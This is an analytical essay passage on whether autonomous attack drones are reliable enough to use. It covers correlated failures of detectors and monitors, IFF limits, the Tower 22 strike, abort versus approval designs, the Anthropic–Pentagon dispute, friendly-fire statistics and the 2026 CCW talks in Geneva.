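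After some failures, a drone can pass its work to others. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a monitor that limits a drone's speed when one of its motors fails, while healthy neighbours take over its search area. This works for a broken motor because the neighbours still fly normally, but fog would probably affect them too.

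An attack drone with no link to an operator can't ask for a decision, so the only autonomy it can give up is its permission to attack. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, argue that an autonomous system should stop or hand over control once its input has shifted by more than a measured amount. In a driving simulation, they brightened every picture by a fixed number of steps on a scale of 0 to 255 and found that the safe limit for the steering software lay somewhere between 40 and 80 steps. Brightness can be measured with one number, but a snowstorm changes a picture in many ways at once, so finding a similar limit for snow would take many more tests.

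The drone also has to react in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers give every monitored condition a threshold, a response and a deadline. In the earlier fog example, a drone has about nine seconds between recognising a vehicle and reaching it. If the monitor waits for three seconds of bad pictures, so that a single blurred frame does not trigger it, the drone has six seconds left to turn away.

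### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Engineers often estimate the value of a monitor by multiplying two error rates. Suppose a detector mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 5 percent of the time, and a monitor misses 10 percent of those errors. If the two failures are independent, the drone acts on the mistake in 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, of encounters with friendly vehicles.

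In fog, the detector and the monitor both work from the same poor camera image. Suppose the monitor now misses 60 percent of the detector's errors. If the detector still makes an error in 5 percent of encounters, then an error gets through in 0.05 × 0.60, or 3 percent, of them. That is 30 mistakes in 1,000 encounters instead of 5. If fog also doubled the detector's error rate to 10 percent, 60 would get through.

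Testers would not discover this if they tested the monitor only on mistakes made in clear weather, where it misses one in ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, recommends testing safeguards separately and together, because one shared fault can disable several of them.

A second camera monitor may help very little if it was trained on the same clear pictures. A safeguard that depends on something else, such as a clock or a radio reply, is more likely to work when the camera fails.

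### Why most soldiers and small drones lack IFF

Identification friend or foe uses radio, which passes through fog with little loss. In the earlier example of 10 enemy vehicles and 90 friendly ones, the software flagged an average of 6 enemy vehicles and 4.5 friendly ones in fog. If 90 percent of the friendly vehicles returned a correct reply, 0.45 of those 4.5 would remain flagged, and the friendly share of the flagged vehicles would fall from 43 percent to 7 percent.

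That calculation assumes that the friendly vehicles carry IFF equipment, and most troops on the ground don't. IFF was developed mainly for aircraft, which are few, expensive and able to power a radio. On the ground, every soldier would need a device, charged batteries and current codes. Each reply would also be a radio signal that might reveal the soldier's position, and an enemy who captured a working device might pass as a friend.

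The drone would need equipment too, and it would have to work out which person or vehicle in a group had replied. The equipment adds weight, cost and power demand to an aircraft that may be designed to fly once. A small drone without its own device also can't identify itself to friendly air defences.

A drone that treated a missing reply to an identification signal as a sign of an enemy would be most dangerous to its own infantry, who are the least likely to carry the equipment that replies.

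Armies can instead share the positions of friendly units on a digital map and forbid attacks near them. These positions go out of date quickly. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s travels 600 metres in two minutes. If the drone's own position is also wrong by 300 metres, it needs a margin of up to 900 metres around a position reported two minutes ago. Once the drone loses its link, it gets no new reports, so the margin has to keep growing until it covers most of the front line.

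IFF and shared positions may also fail together. Jamming that stops new position reports from reaching the drone can block IFF replies if it covers their frequencies too.

### What happened at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan. It killed three US soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people.

The next day, two unnamed US officials said the enemy drone may have been mistaken for an American drone that was returning to the base at the time. This may be why nobody tried to shoot down the enemy drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

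About a week later a different explanation appeared. The Intercept (2024) cited a preliminary military finding, first reported by the Washington Post, that the base never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for an old radar to pick up. An airman who served there in 2023 told The Intercept that the radar was broken 80 percent of the time.

The full Army investigation contradicted that finding. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account of the report, though the Army withheld over half of its more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on their screen, approaching from the south. The crew were still watching the American drone as it landed, with a powerful camera also trained on it, and the explosion came at 5:35.

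Investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The radars could not tell whether an object was a drone. Investigators also described an exhausted night shift, poor training and confusion about who could give orders.

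The first explanation was probably wrong on an important point. In the later account, the friendly drone drew the crew's attention, and nobody identified the other drone as friendly or hostile before it hit.

Better IFF on the American drone would have helped only a little, since the crew already knew which one it was. IFF could not have identified the other object, which might still have been a bird. Someone had to investigate that object within four minutes. Army Central had also denied the base's request for a weapon that could shoot a drone down, so the base had only electronic systems to disrupt a drone's flight. With a prompt warning, people could still have gone to the bunkers.

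The error at Tower 22 was the reverse of friendly fire, but guarding against one can increase the risk of the other. If the base had been able to fire automatically at anything unidentified, it might have stopped the attack, but it would also have endangered any returning American drone whose IFF had failed.

### Abort commands and human approval

A person can stop an attack by sending an abort command or, if the drone needs human approval, by withholding it. If the link fails, an abort command can't reach the drone and the attack goes ahead, whereas a drone that needs approval doesn't attack because it never receives it.

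Suppose the link works during 70 percent of attacks, and an operator who can see the target spots 90 percent of the drone's mistakes. If the drone attacks unless the operator aborts, the operator stops 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, of wrong attacks, and 37 percent go ahead. If the drone needs approval to attack, a wrong attack goes ahead only when the link works and the operator misses the mistake, which is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent. However, the drone then also gives up the 30 percent of good attacks for which it has no link.

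Human approval can also fail in the same conditions as the software. In fog, the operator works from the same grey picture, perhaps with a box labelled "tank" drawn on it, and crews who over-trust automation may accept the label. Approval helps most when the operator has information the drone lacks, such as a radio message that a friendly column is passing through the area.

Approval can also expire. If an operator approves one vehicle as a target and the drone loses it behind trees, the approval should not carry over to the next vehicle the software finds.

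Some designs let the drone reject a person's order. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) describes a drone that blocks a requested manoeuvre if it would break a safety rule, and that can return to a safe point after an interruption. Blocking is useful because software can misinterpret speech or gestures, and operators make mistakes. An armed drone may reject an order to attack, but it should always carry out an order to stop.

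### A safe fallback for an armed drone without a link

A car in trouble can often pull over, but an attack drone has no equally safe option because it carries explosives and its battery is running down.

The safest fallback is for the drone to stop attacking, then make the warhead safe, then come down in a place that people chose before launch because they expected nobody to be there. If the drone loses permission to attack as soon as a check fails, a later navigation fault is less likely to lead to a deliberate strike on the wrong target. A crash is also less likely to kill anyone if the warhead is already safe.

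Returning to base is often no safer, because the drone would carry its warhead towards friendly troops when its position may be wrong. Circling until the link returns uses up the battery and lets wind drift build up. Attacking the last known target is worse still, because friendly troops may have reached that spot since the drone last saw it.

The drone must also turn away while it has enough charge to reach a landing area. At 20 m/s it can reach one 3.6 km away in three minutes in still air, but a 10 m/s headwind doubles that time, so a fixed four-minute reserve would be too short. The software therefore has to calculate the reserve from the wind and battery charge it measures during the flight.

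Every part of the fallback has to work on board, without the camera software that may have triggered it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that local protection keep working when remote services fail. Hand-written rules, a clock and a mechanical or electronic safety device on the warhead are easier to test than a neural network.

The fallback still carries risks. The warhead's safety device can fail, civilians may have moved into the landing area, and a drone that lands intact leaves explosives on the ground for someone to find. The army also loses a drone every time a monitor raises a false alarm, which pressures commanders to loosen its threshold.

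## Should armed forces wait for proof of reliability?

An army that waits for proof has to fight in the meantime with remote-controlled drones, artillery and infantry. Waiting is safer only if those methods do less harm than autonomous drones would, and no public study appears to compare them.

The debate is about predictability as well as reliability. Reliability is how often a weapon does what its user intended, and predictability is how well the user can foresee what it will do. A drone that fails in fog and only in fog is predictable, so a commander can keep it on the ground when fog is likely. A drone that attacks one friendly vehicle in 1,000, for reasons nobody understands, is more reliable but less predictable.

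### Too unreliable for now

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. He said the company would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk.

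Amodei left open the future use of fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, and he supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to agree to "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the Pentagon's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the disputed uses. *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a September briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says that the Pentagon blacklisted the company and a court struck the blacklisting down. The ruling doesn't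 settle whether the models are reliable enough.

Amodei's warning deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its own models well and risked a contract by refusing. But his statement contains no failure rates or test results, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how often a weapon would fail.

Amodei's claim also has little relevance to most attack drones. Ukraine's ZIR kit, for example, runs a small vision model that only recognises objects, and a large general-purpose model's mistakes don't show how often such a detector would confuse a truck with a tank. The claim is more relevant to systems like Scout AI's, in which a very large model planned the mission. The evidence that small detectors fail in bad weather comes from separate experiments, such as *AegisBench*.

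### Judgement in close combat

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if test results improved. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that AI cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, even with more data and computing power.

Ray Ramos bases his argument partly on a friendly-fire incident under his own command. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

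The incident shows that a well-trained person with several sources of information can still attack his own side, but not that software would have done worse. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he wants a person to make the final decision. He argues that soldiers infer intent and weigh context, for example to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, while software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

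Recognising a friendly vehicle is a narrower and easier task than judging a stranger's intentions, so software might do the first well and still fail at the second. But context matters for both. For example, an operator who has heard on the radio that a friendly column is late may hesitate to fire on a vehicle that looks exactly like a target.

Tests could settle part of this disagreement. If software attacked friendly forces less often than experienced soldiers did in realistic, confusing scenes, the case for human judgement would have to rest on something other than results, such as who takes responsibility. Ramos, for example, took responsibility by telling his commander at once that the decision had been his.

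### Effects a commander can foresee

The Red Cross argument is mainly about predictability. The laws of war require attackers to direct attacks at military targets and limit their effects, which they can't do if they don't know what a weapon will hit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

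The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under restrictions, so it isn't asking armies to wait for all of them. It supports requiring the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and requiring developers to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". Its paper doesn't give a number for "adequately".

A delay between a weapon's activation and its strike makes the outcome harder to predict. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, points out that a soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time (Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). The soldier is then legally protected, but the weapon may not detect the change.

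### What waiting costs

The main practical argument against waiting is that jamming can cut a drone's link to the person who must approve its attack. The enemy gun that the drone was looking for then keeps firing, and the army may have to send soldiers against it.

CSIS attributes a several-fold rise in successful strikes to autonomous navigation, but an army can get much of that improvement from last-mile autonomy while keeping human approval. How much it would lose by waiting for proof of reliability therefore depends on how many more targets it would hit if it also removed human approval, and there is no reliable public figure for that.

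Suppose last-mile drones hit their targets on 70 of every 100 missions, and letting the software pick targets without human approval when the link fails raises this to 80. If every ten extra hits save one soldier's life, and each attack on a friendly vehicle kills two soldiers, the change saves lives overall only if it causes fewer than one such attack per 200 missions.

The army would need about 600 missions without a friendly-fire attack to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one attack in 200 missions. If it took 100 extra hits to save one life, the acceptable limit would be one attack in 2,000 missions, and the army would need about 6,000 missions without an attack. The amount of proof an army needs therefore depends on how many lives the drone would save, and a desperate army can reasonably accept less proof than an army that is winning comfortably.

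This sum leaves out civilians, who bear some of the risk but may get none of the benefit. It also leaves out what happens after a mistake. An army that removes human approval too early could lose the use of its drones, much as the US Army lost the use of Patriot in 2003.

### How often people shoot their own side

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 146 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, according to *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The study argued that an often-quoted estimate of about 2 percent for earlier wars was much too low, and that 15 to 20 percent may be normal.

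Even the Gulf War figure is uncertain as a guide to other wars. Treating the deaths as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 17 to 32 percent, but one mistaken attack can kill several people, so the true uncertainty is greater. In longer and bloodier wars, units may never find out whose shell or bullet killed someone.

The share also depends on how dangerous the enemy is. Other causes accounted for 111 of the 146 deaths. If they had killed ten times as many Americans, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up 3 percent of the total, although American troops would have made the same mistakes.

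This 24 percent is a share of deaths, while Patriot's 18 percent is a share of engagements, so the lower Patriot figure does not mean that the machine was safer. Neither figure measures how often a person or a weapon attacks a friendly vehicle after encountering one.

A fair comparison would give operators and software the same missions, with the same vehicles, weather, distances and jamming. Testers would count how many friendly vehicles each attacked. They would also count how many enemy vehicles each hit, because a drone that never fires would have a perfect friendly-fire record. The operators should get their usual radio reports and be as short of sleep as they normally are. Testers should also try software that needs human approval to attack, because the combination may work best.

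Such a trial would have to be large. If operators attacked 1 percent of the friendly vehicles they encountered and software attacked 0.5 percent, testers would need about 4,700 encounters for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### The Pentagon keeps the option open

The Pentagon says people remain in charge. According to NDTV, an official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said its new network of AI agents would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

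US targeting doctrine, which the military revised in April without publishing it, describes current practice as a human initiating actions and envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It gives the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI as reasons why completely autonomous systems may become necessary.

The official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future, so the two don't contradict each other. They also help explain the dispute with Anthropic, because a department that says it doesn't use fully autonomous weapons may still refuse a contract that would stop it from using them later.

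The doctrine's argument about speed is strongest for missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to respond. It is weaker for a small attack drone, whose operator often has time to approve a target but no working link to the drone. Rivals' progress may make waiting riskier, but it doesn't make an army's drones any less likely to attack its own troops.

The doctrine warns the military against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of attacks. But monitoring is a weak safeguard if people trust the system too much, as Patriot's crews did, and nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its communications link.

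### Autonomy within limits

Armed forces could compromise by allowing full autonomy only against certain targets, in certain places and in certain weather. Gisel says the risks are relatively limited when a warship's defences fire at incoming missiles on the high seas. The missiles have identifiable signatures, and sailors supervise the system even though they don't approve each shot. He is more worried about loitering weapons that search for enemy radars, because the radars may be on infrastructure that civilians also use.

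Ramos makes a similar exception for high altitudes, the open ocean and structured airspace, where there is less clutter to confuse the software. But the Patriot shootings show that a clear sky does not prevent friendly fire when many friendly aircraft are flying in it.

Limits on targets protect civilians better than they protect friendly troops. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. This would help protect civilians because a tank seldom becomes a civilian object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon. But the rule wouldn't stop a drone from attacking a friendly tank. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would protect friendly infantry better, provided the drone didn't mistake them for something else.

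Weather limits depend on accurate forecasts. Suppose a drone attacks 0.1 percent of the friendly vehicles it encounters in clear air and 5 percent in fog. Its army lets it fly without human approval only when the forecast is clear, but one in ten of those flights runs into fog. If the drone encounters as many friendly vehicles per flight in fog as in clear air, it attacks 0.59 percent of them overall (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5), almost six times the clear-air rate. To keep the overall rate below 0.2 percent, no more than about one flight in 50 could run into fog.

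A crew can't guarantee that, as the HX-2's aborted flight near Pokrovsk showed, and an onboard monitor would catch only some of the mistakes.

A commander can know some limits before launch, such as how long the drone will search and which types of object it may attack, but must predict the weather, the drone's position and the movements of friendly troops. If each of these three has a 95 percent chance of staying within its limit, and they are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. In practice they are not independent, because one storm can push all three past their limits.

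The safest limits leave room for the predictions to be wrong. A navigation error of 1 km could bring the drone over friendly troops who are 1 km from the search zone, but not over troops 50 km away. A commander can therefore be confident of avoiding friendly fire in a short attack deep behind enemy lines, but much less confident near a contested front, where jamming makes autonomy most attractive. Distance from friendly troops does not protect civilians, as the strike in Zaporizhzhia showed.

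### What states agreed in Geneva

States nearly agreed on an international text that included a call for reliability, then removed the word. They were negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injuries. Its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text overnight on 4–5 September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

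The July draft contained the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability that the ICRC supported. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and Russia and the United States were among those that weakened it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, said the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). That is a lower standard than reliability, because an unreliable drone could meet it if its commander understood that it was likely to attack friendly tanks in fog.

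The text also calls for human judgement and control, but states disagree about what this means. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Just before the September text was adopted, Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The new word order might let software exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended putting "human" before both words.

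Türkiye also said the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a meeting the following week, Russia said each state should choose its own methods of control.

One measure in the draft would affect re-planning because it called for assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Such a rule would stop a drone from switching to another tank if an operator had approved only one as a target. But if the operator had approved every tank in a search zone, the drone could switch from an enemy tank to a friendly one without changing its parameters. Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. The draft also called for the ability to deactivate the weapon, which is hard to guarantee for a drone without a communications link.

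The CCW's review conference on 16–20 November ran into the early hours of the 21st. It gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook but failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This CNA is the Singaporean broadcaster, not the American research organisation mentioned earlier.

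The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The experts could still restore the requirements on predictability and reliability, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member state could block the change. In the meantime, each country will decide for itself how much proof its armed forces need.
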